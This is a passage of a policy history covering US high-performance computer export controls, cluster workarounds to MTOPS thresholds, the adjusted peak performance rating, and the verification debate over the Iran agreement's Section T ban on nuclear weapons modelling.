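In April 1997 William Reinsch, who ran the Bureau of Export Administration, told Congress that 47 American supercomputers were in use in China. By June, according to Johnston, there were reports of hundreds of machines rated above 2,000 MTOPS. Buyers had bought computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just below the limit, and then added boards to make them faster.

The most prominent purchase was a Silicon Graphics Power Challenge XL for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Silicon Graphics said the machine had 16 processors, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*, though Johnston gives the number as about 32. The Academy does a great deal of ordinary science, but it had also developed sonar for submarines and membranes for enriching uranium, and had studied the effects of underground nuclear tests. Its computers were on a network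 behind firewalls, so outsiders could not easily tell which ones were used for military work. The export rule required the seller to classify the Academy as either civilian or military, though parts of it were evidently both.

The Cox committee found that in December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems server to a laboratory under the Academy. Before delivery, the buyer changed to an institute in Changsha. The reseller later told Sun that the institute was a college that wanted the computer for teaching and research.

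A Commerce Department enforcement official asked the American embassy about the institute and passed the answer to Sun, which began trying to recover the computer. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties. It then said that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company, which American officials linked to China's defence science commission. The Commerce Department penalised Sun for supplying the institute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003) describes the institute as a military end user that taught courses in missile and rocket technology.

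Sun recovered the server in November 1997. That was a better outcome than in either Russian case, and it depended on somebody in Washington becoming suspicious of the buyer.

### Why the judgement fell to the seller

Silicon Graphics shipped its computers to Russia under a general licence, a standing permission that exporters could use without applying. For computers of this speed, the licence covered only civilian buyers. The company decided its buyer qualified, and no official reviewed that decision before the shipment left.

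The rule also made violations harder to prove. The Cox committee explained that before 1996, exporting a high-performance computer to almost any country without an individual licence was itself a violation. Afterwards, the Commerce Department had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer did military or weapons work. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project called this a "dishonor system", in which an exporter made money if it "closes its eyes and holds its nose". The regulations did count deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but investigators still had to reconstruct what people at the company had known, which could take years.

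The table lists the penalties for the three sales. The figures for Silicon Graphics come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003), a collection of cases meant to warn other exporters.

| Seller | Recipient | First shipment | Case settled | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Russian subsidiary | Arzamas-16 | October 1996 | July 1998 | $8.5 million criminal, $171,000 civil |
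| Silicon Graphics | Chelyabinsk-70 | September 1996 | January 2003 | $1 million criminal, $182,000 civil |
| Sun and two subsidiaries | Changsha institute | February 1997 | December 2003 | $291,000 civil |

Silicon Graphics' civil fine also covered other offences, including unlicensed exports to the Israeli defence ministry, and Sun's covered others including unlicensed exports to the Egyptian army. Sun's Hong Kong reseller paid another $22,000. IBM's criminal fine was the legal maximum and about four times the $2.1 million that the sales had brought in, which other exporters probably noticed. The government also banned all three companies from exporting but suspended the bans, so they could keep trading if they followed the rules.

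Government review before shipment would have stopped some of these sales more easily than others. Any official who looked up the Chelyabinsk institute would have recognised it as a weapons site. Review would have been less likely to stop IBM's subsidiary, which knew its customer was a weapons laboratory and sold through a Russian intermediary.

### The 1998 defence authorisation act

Congress required such a review in sections 1211 to 1215 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. The provisions grew out of an amendment by Floyd Spence, a Republican, and Ronald Dellums, a Democrat, the two senior members of the House National Security Committee. They applied to tier 3:

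- An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object.
- If any of them objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Sales to known military users needed a licence from the start.
- An increase in the threshold could take effect only 180 days after the President's report justifying it. Changes to the list of tier 3 countries required 120 days' notice.
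- Officials had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery, whether or not it had needed a licence. The Secretary of Commerce could make exceptions, but had to explain them in detail.

Samuel Berger, the National Security Advisor, called the law's proposed language an "unacceptable limit" on the President's authority over foreign policy and threatened a veto, but the White House backed down. Johnston thought ten days was a reasonable compromise because it gave officials some time to look at a sale without crippling delays for the industry. Opponents later tried to repeal the provisions, but the House rejected that attempt in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

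The reviews produced very different results for different countries. GAO broke down its count of tier 3 approvals up to August 1999 by country, and showed how many of the computers had needed a licence because the buyer or the use might be sensitive:

| Country | Computers approved | Licensed as possibly sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,924 | 48 | 2.5% |
| Russia | 503 | 3 | 0.6% |
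| India | 113 | 79 | 69.9% |

These figures leave out applications that the government denied, so they do not show how often officials objected. India's nuclear tests probably made officials quicker to object to Indian buyers, and they may also have known more about those buyers. A November 1998 Defense Department study quoted by the Cox committee warned that the department assumed a buyer was legitimate if it had no information about that buyer. Ten days was also too short to verify what exporters and foreign buyers had told officials. The low share for China is therefore weak evidence that nearly all the Chinese buyers were civilian.

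The process also still depended on exporters to start it. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, Silicon Graphics shipped an Origin 2000 computer to China in October 1998 without a licence or a notification. The government was still investigating the company's sale to Chelyabinsk-70 at the time.

### Visits after delivery

The United States had done almost no checks in China before the act. In January 1998 the Republican majority on a Senate subcommittee complained that no supercomputer exported to China had been checked before licensing or visited after delivery. That month the Commerce Department drafted rules that would reportedly have let buyers report on their own use of the computers, with no penalty for failing to report. Milhollin said the department was treating supercomputers "like blenders and fishing rods". Computer companies opposed the draft too, because they thought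 the United States could not enforce reporting requirements on foreign firms.

By September 1999, officials had completed 104 visits, covering only about 27 per cent of the fiscal year 1998 exports they had to check. Two-thirds of the computers they had not visited were in China. The Commerce Department told GAO that trying to visit the earlier Chinese shipments would be futile and a poor use of its limited resources.

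China had resisted American inspections since the early 1980s on grounds of sovereignty. In June 1998 the two governments reached an arrangement, but China attached five conditions:

- It would treat American requests for a check as non-binding.
- One of its own ministries would carry out any check.
- American embassy and consulate staff could attend only if China invited them.
- China would decide when a check took place, and whether it took place at all.
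- It would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived.

The Cox committee thought these conditions made the arrangement useless. A Commerce official told the committee that an American commercial attaché was present when the Chinese ministry carried out checks, so in practice China did issue invitations. But by mid-November 1998, officials had completed only one check, and one more was pending.

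The arrangement did not let officials check computers that had arrived in China before it began, or another 82 that went there afterwards without meeting its terms. In January 1999 the Commerce Department issued rules to make future shipments eligible for checks. Reinsch had said that exporters would have to seek certificates from the Chinese government stating how the buyer would use the computer. The Chinese office responsible reportedly had a staff of five, while China was buying hundreds of these computers a year.

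The completed visits were therefore mostly in countries that admitted inspectors more readily. Their clean results provide very little information about China, which had bought the most computers.

A visit could confirm that a computer was at the right address. A missing machine would suggest that the buyer had sold it or moved it to a military site, and the prospect of a visit might deter a buyer from doing either. But China could move a computer after six months without risking another check, and inspectors could not learn what a machine had calculated by looking at it.

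Energy Department officials said it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. GAO explained that experts could examine a computer's internal data, but that this would be costly and intrusive. The officials who made the visits had no specific computer training. Commerce officials said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and were not monitoring any computer remotely, so the government was not using the main inspection powers that its own safeguard plans gave it. It relied largely on exporters to watch how customers used their machines.

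A visit of this kind to Chelyabinsk-70 would have shown that the Silicon Graphics servers were where the company had sent them. The problem was the buyer's identity, which officials could have learned from a directory they already had.

### The Cox committee and the replies

The Cox committee's 1999 report gave the fullest public account of the Chinese purchases. Exporters shipped 23 computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to China without a licence in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and gave notice of another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. Another 23 licensed machines brought the possible total to 603, though the 434 were planned sales, some of which may not have gone ahead. About 77 per cent of the computers were modest machines rated below 4,000 MTOPS.

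The committee found that Chinese organisations working on missiles, spacecraft, submarines and military aircraft had obtained American high-performance computers. It argued that the United States had no effective way to check on these computers, so China might have diverted some to unauthorised uses, including nuclear weapons work. The committee could show that diversion was possible, but it had far less evidence that it had happened. It documented how the Sun server reached Changsha and how an American company illegally exported computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992, but neither case showed an American computer running a Chinese weapons code.

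China had answered similar allegations in 1997 by saying that it had bought the computers through normal trade channels for weather forecasting, earthquake disaster prevention and other scientific work, and had broken no agreement. Many of the machines probably did such work. But China asked other governments to take its word for this while refusing the inspections that might have supported its claim.

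Reinsch defended the sales the same year, rejecting the view that China was an enemy. He said that export policy should support engagement with China and well-paid American jobs while blocking sales that posed a significant security risk. It remained unclear whether the government could identify those sales. In January 1998 his colleague Roger Majak conceded that the department was "not satisfied" with its access to computers in China.

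The Cox committee also wanted the government to study what the exports had contributed to foreign weapons programmes. The Energy Department and the CIA began that study in the spring of 1999 on the National Security Council's instructions. The President announced higher export thresholds in July, and that autumn a council official told GAO that the study was still unfinished.

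## Clusters of ordinary computers and the end of the old measure

The licences, notifications and visits of the 1990s all applied to individual computers. Buyers could avoid them by linking many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. India had done something similar with PARAM, and by the end of the decade a university department could build a cluster from standard parts.

### How a cluster gets round a threshold

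Each computer in a cluster has its own processor and memory and exchanges data with the others over a network. In a simulation that divides a weapon into a mesh of small cells, each computer handles one block of cells. It calculates the next time step for its block, sends the values at the block's edges to the computers handling the neighbouring blocks, and waits for their values before starting another step.

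Suppose 64 computers share a mesh with 1,000 cells along each side. Each gets a cube of about 15.6 million cells, and only 2.4 per cent of them lie on the surface, where the computer must send their values to its neighbours. With 1,000 computers the cubes are smaller, and the share on the surface rises to about 6 per cent. More computers therefore finish the arithmetic sooner but spend a larger share of their time exchanging results. Monte Carlo calculations divide more easily, because different computers can follow different neutrons and add up the totals at the end.

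An export licence covers an item that crosses a border, but the buyer usually assembles a cluster afterwards, in its own building. The buyer can order the computers from several dealers over several months. If each computer is below the threshold, no shipment needs a licence on performance grounds, and no single shipment shows that the buyer plans to link the machines.

In December 2000, GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The threshold for tier 3 was then 28,000 MTOPS. The 70,000 figure came from a Commerce Department advisory committee whose members included computer companies, which wanted looser controls, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed it. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost.

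GAO also found clusters in India and published a photograph of one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research. Another Indian facility, which GAO did not name, advertised a new design that combined clusters of workstations with commercial network equipment. That facility was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American exporters needed a licence to sell it even ordinary computers. A list of named users can in principle restrict sales of cluster parts that fall below a performance threshold, but only if the seller knows where the parts are going.

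### Why the ratings do not add up

In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processors rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Ten single-processor computers, each rated at 3,000 MTOPS, have a combined rating of 30,000, which is above the threshold of 28,000. A buyer could also import two of the 26,000 MTOPS computers due in early 2001 without a licence, for a combined rating of 52,000.

These sums exaggerate what the buyer gets. GAO warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, because the result leaves out the time a cluster takes to distribute tasks and exchange intermediate results. Some of the work may also have to happen in sequence, on one computer, while the others wait. If s is the share of the work that nobody can divide, n computers finish the job faster than one computer by a factor of at most

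1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

This formula is known as Amdahl's law. If 5 per cent of the work cannot be divided, ten computers are only 6.9 times as fast as one. The cluster with a combined rating of 30,000 MTOPS then does the job at the speed of a 20,700 MTOPS machine. The buyer would need 17 of these computers to pass 28,000 MTOPS, and no number of them would reach 60,000, because the speed-up always stays below 20. Communication delays would slow the cluster further.

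For this job, the buyer needs 17 cheap computers rather than the ten expected from simple addition, which is still an easy purchase. But a different job, in which a quarter of the work cannot be divided among machines, can never run more than four times as fast as on one machine. A cluster therefore has no single rating that holds for all problems, which makes it hard to compare with any threshold.

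According to Livermore's analysis, even the best clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Government and industry specialists told GAO that some applications could not run on clusters, and that battlefield tasks needing very quick answers might be impractical on them. They thought thresholds on single machines could still be useful if any of those applications were militarily important. The President's August 2000 report to Congress also said that a small number of applications still needed traditional computers, but did not identify them.

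Nuclear weapons work was probably not one of the exceptions, since the American laboratories were already rewriting their codes to run on linked commercial computers. In March 2001 Jeffrey Phillips, a GAO analyst, told senators that China could use computers of only 6,000 or 7,000 MTOPS to help design new warheads, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001). Two or three ordinary processors together had that rating. Phillips associated computers of around 85,000 MTOPS with maintaining an arsenal without tests.

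Lack of skill was not a great obstacle to building a cluster either. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that people in China and India had the necessary skills, and that laboratory staff were in contact with builders abroad who were solving similar technical problems. University computer science departments taught the necessary programming, which was much like programming commercial parallel machines.

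Running a cluster was harder because somebody had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between the computers, their disks and long-term storage. American laboratories paid manufacturers for software to automate this. Without it, staff had to do this work by hand, though Livermore's analysts expected that to matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

Clustering also raised the possibility of using computers that nobody had exported. At the Senate hearing, Robert Bennett described a plan by Juno, an internet provider, to run calculations on its subscribers' home computers while they were idle. Juno claimed that the combined machines would be the world's fastest supercomputer. Bennett wondered if Saddam Hussein could use such a network without importing any computers. The concern was reasonable for problems that divide into independent pieces. But home internet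 connections would have been far too slow for most mesh calculations, and a weapons laboratory would have had to trust strangers' computers with its work.

### The 85,000 MTOPS threshold

The government had discussed clusters in its reports to Congress in 2000, but had based its thresholds on forecasts for individual machines. In January 2001 it took clusters into account. The Defense Department estimated the performance tier 3 countries could reach through clustering by the end of that year, and President Clinton raised the threshold from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS.

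GAO criticised this decision too, although it had just declared the old controls ineffective because of clusters. In her GAO testimony, *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, Westin (2001) pointed out that the new threshold took effect almost a year before the date in the Defense Department's estimate. Officials also could not support their claim that tier 3 countries had the expertise to build clusters of any performance. GAO's two positions are consistent because a threshold can fail to stop a determined laboratory and still delay a less capable one. GAO wanted the government to find out how much delay it was giving up.

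The increase also raised the notification level to 85,000 MTOPS, so officials would no longer routinely review sales below the licensing threshold. Between February 1998 and September 2000, exporters had submitted 3,764 complete notifications, and officials asked for a licence application in 204 of those cases. They approved 39 with conditions, formally denied 12 and returned the other 153, some because of worries about the buyer and others because the paperwork was incomplete. Westin said that nobody could judge how much the 165 unapproved cases mattered, because the government had not assessed what the exports would have meant for national security.

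### Proposed replacements

By 2000 officials and manufacturers agreed that MTOPS was outdated. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly data reached the processor from memory. GAO collected twelve ideas for improving or replacing the controls but did not test whether they would work.

Several proposals were for new ways to rate a computer. The Commerce Department's advisory committee considered counting processors, so that a machine with eight or more, for example, would need a licence. Exporters would have an easier calculation, and officials would not have to revise the rule whenever chips became faster. But a processor count was no better than MTOPS as an indicator of performance. Experts also disagreed about what counted as one processor, and the rule would need exceptions for very fast single processors and unusual designs.

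The committee also looked at benchmarks, which are standard test programs. The leading candidate was Linpack, which measures how fast a computer solves a large set of linear equations. A benchmark measures a machine's actual performance, but the result depends on the operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the buyer will install. Industry representatives doubted that companies would ever agree on a test, and they expected designers to find ways around whichever one the government chose.

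Another approach was to tie the threshold to the market. Sandia National Laboratory suggested that every six months the Commerce Secretary identify the processors in mass production and set the threshold at a multiple of one processor's performance. A manufacturer might first have to sell 100 or 500 units of a model in the United States to show that it was an ordinary commercial product. Critics doubted the sales data and the government's ability to keep up. One official objected that the method ignored national security, since a computer's popularity is a poor measure of what a weapons designer could do with it.

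Other experts proposed setting the threshold by the Top500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers. A machine fast enough to rank 500th, or perhaps 250th or 100th, would need a licence. The ranking relied on a test that anyone could repeat, and one new chip would not suddenly shift the threshold. GAO recorded no specific objection to this idea. One weakness, which it shares with the sales index, is that the threshold would rise with the market even if the computing needed for a weapon stayed the same.

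The 1998 Stanford study had suggested rating each computer at the highest performance its owner could reach by upgrading it. But next-generation chips could raise performance beyond what officials had assumed at the time of sale, and buyers could still link computers together.

None of these measures solved the cluster problem. Livermore's analysts discussed raising the threshold to the level clusters had reached, which was then 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS, so that the rules at least reflected what buyers could do. The January 2001 increase followed the same reasoning. Critics asked how officials would choose the cluster level consistently, since it depends on the application.

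The remaining ideas were to monitor computers remotely or to control software, rather than to control computers by their speed. A Defense Department official described research into encryption that would stop military programs from running on unauthorised machines. His colleague suggested programs that would destroy themselves if someone tampered with them. Most officials and industry experts thought that the software worth protecting was already secret or under export controls, and that commercial software was impossible to control. Anyone could download Linux for free, along with some of the programs that clusters used.

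President Clinton nevertheless proposed in January 2001 to drop controls on computer hardware for all but seven countries and strengthen those on software. Westin objected that nobody had yet identified or developed the new software controls. Such controls would also have done little to hinder a state that wrote its own weapons code.

Controlling the switches and cards that connect the computers in a cluster would have addressed the problem most directly. But manufacturers around the world made this equipment, often cheaply, so the United States would have needed binding agreements with the other producing countries. Industry representatives thought governments could control only some of the most advanced products, whose buyers still depended on the manufacturer for support.

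The Defense Department could instead have accepted that other countries would get the computers and prepared countermeasures against weapons designed with them. To do that, it would have had to know which military programmes the computers had helped. Commerce answered that the best countermeasure was to keep American forces supplied with good computers, and Defense said it already assessed foreign threats continuously. GAO replied that neither department had shown that it had identified any threats from high-performance computing.

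One idea still under review was to measure how fast data could move between a computer's processors and its main memory. Officials hoped this would separate traditional supercomputers from machines built with ordinary chips. Industry experts put the market for the traditional type at about 300 machines a year, few enough to track.

### Adjusted peak performance

The government eventually pursued that aim with a simpler measure that distinguished ordinary processors from vector processors. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and had been the basis of Cray's supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS made cheap machines look too similar to vector machines. MTOPS also counted operations on short numbers, which could double a computer's apparent capacity for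 scientific work. Ordinary chips had become good at these operations because they help with sound and video.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in December 2005 to replace the old rating with adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States made the change in April 2006. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT). For a whole computer, the formula amounts to

APP = 0.9V + 0.3N

V is the combined peak speed of the vector processors, and N is the combined peak speed of all the others, both measured in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second. A computer with a peak speed of two trillion operations per second therefore rates 1.8 WT if it uses vector processors and 0.6 WT if it uses ordinary ones. The first threshold was 0.75 WT, so only the vector machine needed a licence because of its performance.

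The Bureau of Industry and Security called the weight of 0.3 a rough approximation based on how the two types performed across a range of applications. Officials had considered adding memory speed or network speed to the formula, but found that this would require confidential data from manufacturers or create new problems of definition.

The threshold has since risen from 0.75 to 70 WT. Wassenaar members agreed to one of the increases in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The latest increase appears to be the one in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), which took effect on 14 March 2023. The last two columns of the table show the peak speed at which a computer reaches each threshold, calculated by applying the formula in reverse.

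| Period | Threshold (WT) | Ordinary processors (trillion operations per second) | Vector processors (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2006 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Until March 2023 | 29 | 97 | 32 |
| From March 2023 | 70 | 233 | 78 |

The 2006 threshold of 0.75 WT was already high for nuclear weapons work. A computer with ordinary processors could run at 2.5 trillion operations per second, faster than the first ASCI machine of 1996, without needing an export licence. That was probably also well above the million MTOPS that the Cox committee considered the minimum for complete three-dimensional warhead modelling. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the threshold partly because China already had clusters of ordinary computers on the Top500 list. It expected the change to cut licence applications by about 90 per cent, or six applications over six months,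 which implies that exporters had been submitting only about one a month.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the threshold, again because of ordinary servers. Machines with sockets for 32 processors were close to the existing threshold of 29 WT, and the next generation of chips would have taken them over it. The bureau mentioned growing demand for such servers in fields such as banking, health care and genetic research. It expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the new threshold only kept pace with the technology.

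The rule still covers very large computers that a manufacturer sells as complete systems, including clusters of its own special design. It also covers assemblies designed to combine processors so that their total exceeds the threshold. The 2006 version also applied to foreign-made computers above the threshold if they contained certain American chips and were going to tier 3 countries.

Some interconnects are also still controlled. The category for these computers includes advanced networking equipment, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. AI chips mostly work with shorter numbers, which APP doesn't count. These chips have been under a separate control since October 2022, and the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised and expanded that control a year later.

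A buyer can still assemble a cluster from computers below the threshold. The 2006 rule barred exporters from using the licence exemption for items they knew would raise a computer above the limit for the destination country. Sales for nuclear or biological weapons work still needed a licence, whatever the computer's speed. Both provisions depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans.

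## The ban on nuclear weapons modelling in the Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran banned computer modelling of nuclear weapons rather than restricting computers. This made sense for a country without nuclear weapons, because personal computers were probably enough to design a simple bomb, and no export rule could keep them out.

The agreement's formal name was the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union lifted sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored the limits. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the agreement and contains its full text.

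### Section T

Most of the agreement concerned the production of uranium and plutonium, but Section T of Annex I covered the design of the weapon itself. In it, Iran promised not to engage in four activities, the first of which was "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". Writing a weapons code or obtaining one from abroad would therefore have been a breach even if nobody in Iran ever ran it.

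| Banned activity | Exception |
|---|---|
| Computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices | None |
| Systems that detonate explosives at many points at once, if suitable for a nuclear device | Non-nuclear use, with approval and monitoring |
| High-speed cameras and flash X-ray machines for studying explosions, if suitable for developing a nuclear device | Non-nuclear use, with approval and monitoring |
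| Neutron sources driven by explosives | None |

The Joint Commission, a committee of the agreement's eight participants, could approve exceptions for technologies such as multi-point detonation systems, which oil exploration laboratories also use. The negotiators left no exception for modelling, probably because oil exploration doesn't require simulating a nuclear bomb.

Much of the arithmetic in a weapons simulation has other uses. Engineers calculate shock waves in metal when they design conventional munitions, and reactor designers calculate how neutrons move. Section T of the agreement did not require Iran to declare programs for these purposes or seek approval for them. An Iranian oil company needed permission and monitoring for a detonation system, but a university could, without telling anyone, write a program that modelled explosives compressing a metal shell, provided that the program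 did not simulate a nuclear device. The permitted program might differ from a banned one in only a few input values.

Section T had no expiry date, although many of Iran's other commitments lasted between 10 and 25 years. The Security Council decided that the agreement's provisions set no precedent for any other state. Iran was therefore the only state to accept the ban, and the test ban treaty did not restrict other states' simulations.

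### What the IAEA found about earlier modelling

Iran denied ever having done the modelling that the agreement banned. In December 2015, shortly before the agreement took effect, the IAEA assessed in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. The agency called the calculations incomplete and fragmented, and acknowledged that some of the modelling also applied to conventional explosives.

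The agency believed that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that later work was uncoordinated. Modelling was the only one of the twelve subjects it examined on which it firmly concluded that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive after 2003. This is plausible, since a few scientists can keep calculating in an office long after their government has closed the test sites and workshops. According to the agency, none of the work went beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. It had no credible indications of weapons work after 2009.

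Most of the evidence on modelling came from the intelligence services of IAEA member states. Before November 2011 they had told the agency about Iranian studies of component arrangements specific to implosion weapons. One state later reported a 2009 project on equations of state, which describe how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature. A weapons code needs them to calculate how metal behaves as the explosives squeeze it.

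The agency also read the scientific literature and noticed similarities between papers that Iranian researchers had published and the studies described in the intelligence, including matching passages of text and some of the same dimensions. These similarities were useful corroboration because the papers were public, so the agency did not have to take a hostile government's word for their contents.

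The agency then questioned Iran. In October 2014, Iranian officials said the papers on neutron calculations drew on the work of one man, who had written a doctoral thesis. They showed the agency the thesis, in Farsi, in April 2015. They said nobody in Iran had ever modelled a nuclear explosive device. They also said the explosives modelling was conventional military work, and refused to discuss it further for that reason. The explanation may have been true, but the agency had no way to test it.

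The assessment does not describe inspectors examining an Iranian computer, program or usage log. American officials could make this kind of check under the safeguard plans attached to export licences. The agency presented its conclusion as a judgement based on all the information it had. In 2011 it had called the underlying information "overall, credible".

People drew different lessons from the findings. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Iranian television that the allegations amounted to scientific studies, according to MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* objected to a New York Times description of Iran as "actively designing a nuclear weapon until 2009", arguing that fragmented modelling was necessary for developing a weapon but not sufficient to design one. The Wisconsin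 Project's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* complained that on most subjects the agency had merely repeated its 2011 evidence because Iran had disclosed so little.

The Arms Control Association was right that the later modelling amounted to little, but Iran's flat denial is much harder to accept. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* (2024) reports that the documents showed Iranian scientists modelling nuclear detonations before 2003. That supports the agency's finding for the earlier period, though it took a theft some fifteen years later to obtain the documents.

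### Whether the agency could verify Section T

Section T did not mention the IAEA. In a September 2017 Reuters interview carried by Business Recorder, Amano, the agency's director general, said "our tools are limited". He said that elsewhere in the agreement Iran had promised to submit declarations, place its activities under safeguards or allow access, but he could find no such promise in Section T. He asked the parties to clarify the section and thought better definitions of the technical terms would help.

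Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, treated this as a serious defect. Iranian officials had already said they would refuse inspections at military sites, and she now accused unnamed countries of trying to shield Iran from even more inspections. "Without inspections, the Iran deal is an empty ..." she said in a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017). President Trump had to decide by mid-October whether to certify that Iran was complying. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, accused Washington of demanding more inspections to sabotage the agreement, according to RFE/RL (2017).

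Russia denied that the IAEA had any role in Section T. Asked whether the agency's mandate over the section should be strengthened, Lavrov (2017), in *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's Remarks to the Media*, replied that it was "impossible to strengthen what does not exist". Any change would need the consent of all the parties, including Iran. His deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, told TASS that Section T dealt with matters outside the agency's competence, and that anyone who insisted on discussing it should go to the Joint Commission. Russia took this position partly because it had long worried that the agency would expand from accounting for nuclear material into checking disarmament.

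*There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the most detailed defence of the existing arrangement. Blanc noted that nobody had credibly claimed Iran was breaking Section T, so the dispute was only about verification. The agency had stated in August 2017 that it was already monitoring Iran's commitments under the section. It reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work with its powers under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access at short notice. For the rest, Blanc pointed to Section Q, the Iran agreement's general procedure for access to undeclared sites.

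The legal text supports Blanc's reading over Lavrov's. The Security Council asked the director general to verify Iran's "nuclear-related commitments" for as long as they lasted, and made no exception for Section T. Section Q also applied to any activity inconsistent with the agreement, which would include banned modelling at a university or a military base.

Under Section Q, the agency first had to tell Iran why it was concerned and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree on a solution. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran must do, by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight, and Iran had three days to comply. The process could take up to 24 days from the request.

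The voting rule initially favoured the Western governments. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the European Union had exactly five votes, so they could outvote Russia, China and Iran. When Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, only four Western votes remained.

A delay of 24 days also matters more for computer files than for buildings. In February 2012 the agency asked to visit a building at Parchin, a military complex where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a weapon. Iran extensively refurbished the site and did not let the agency in until September 2015. Even so, the agency's samples contained no trace of the explosive chemicals that Iran said it had stored there, and satellite images supported earlier signs of a large cylinder at the site in 2000. Someone with a weapons code can copy it to a disk and replace the computer's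 drive in an afternoon, and satellite images would not show the change.

IAEA technical managers reportedly wanted Iran to declare any earlier work or equipment that Section T now banned, as a baseline for inspectors, and wanted the parties to agree on detailed specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc doubted the value of the declaration because Iran's account would almost certainly be incomplete and misleading, and he thought intelligence was more reliable. He also warned that a list of specifications might in effect permit Iran to work just below its limits. Chinese computer buyers had done much the same with the American export threshold in the 1990s.

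Blanc's objections are reasonable, but the agency still depended heavily on someone else discovering the modelling first. Section Q gave it the right to ask about a suspicious project and to seek access, but neither Section Q nor Section T specified which of Iran's many computers inspectors should examine. Amano's complaint was therefore sound, even if Russia was wrong about his mandate.

### The claims made since 2024

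The next allegations of Iranian modelling came from intelligence agencies. In June 2024, two American officials, a current Israeli official and a former one told Axios that their governments were examining information, obtained around March, about computer modelling by Iranian scientists that could be used for nuclear weapons research. The purpose of the modelling was unclear. Some officials in both governments found it worrying, while others called it a "blip" that did not mean Iran had changed its policy.

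By then the United States had left the agreement and could not use its procedures. Instead, it warned Iran privately, both directly and through a third country, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Iran offered explanations for the activities and said it was not working on a weapon. American and Israeli officials said the exchange and other information had addressed some of their concerns. A US official added that he saw no sign of the main activities Iran would need to produce a testable device.

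Yaakov Nagel, a former Israeli national security adviser, told Axios that several dozen Iranian scientists were doing technical work necessary for a bomb "under an academic umbrella", through experiments that also had civilian uses. He said Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had avoided formally approving the work so that he could deny it. This is possible but hard to disprove, since the lack of an order from Khamenei would fit both a secret programme and ordinary research.

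The governments published very little to support the claims. In July 2024 the US Director of National Intelligence sent Congress a one-page assessment that since 2020 Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device". The page did not identify the activities. Lipin (2024) reported in *Researchers*, an article for Voice of America, that the modelling had probably influenced the assessment.

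The most substantial public case that Iran had broken the modelling ban came from outside government. In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) examined the open scientific literature for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. They concluded that Iran had probably violated the ban since the agreement took effect in 2016. They argued that Iran had a long history of calling weapons work civilian or non-nuclear, as the stolen archive showed, and that modelling was easy to disguise.

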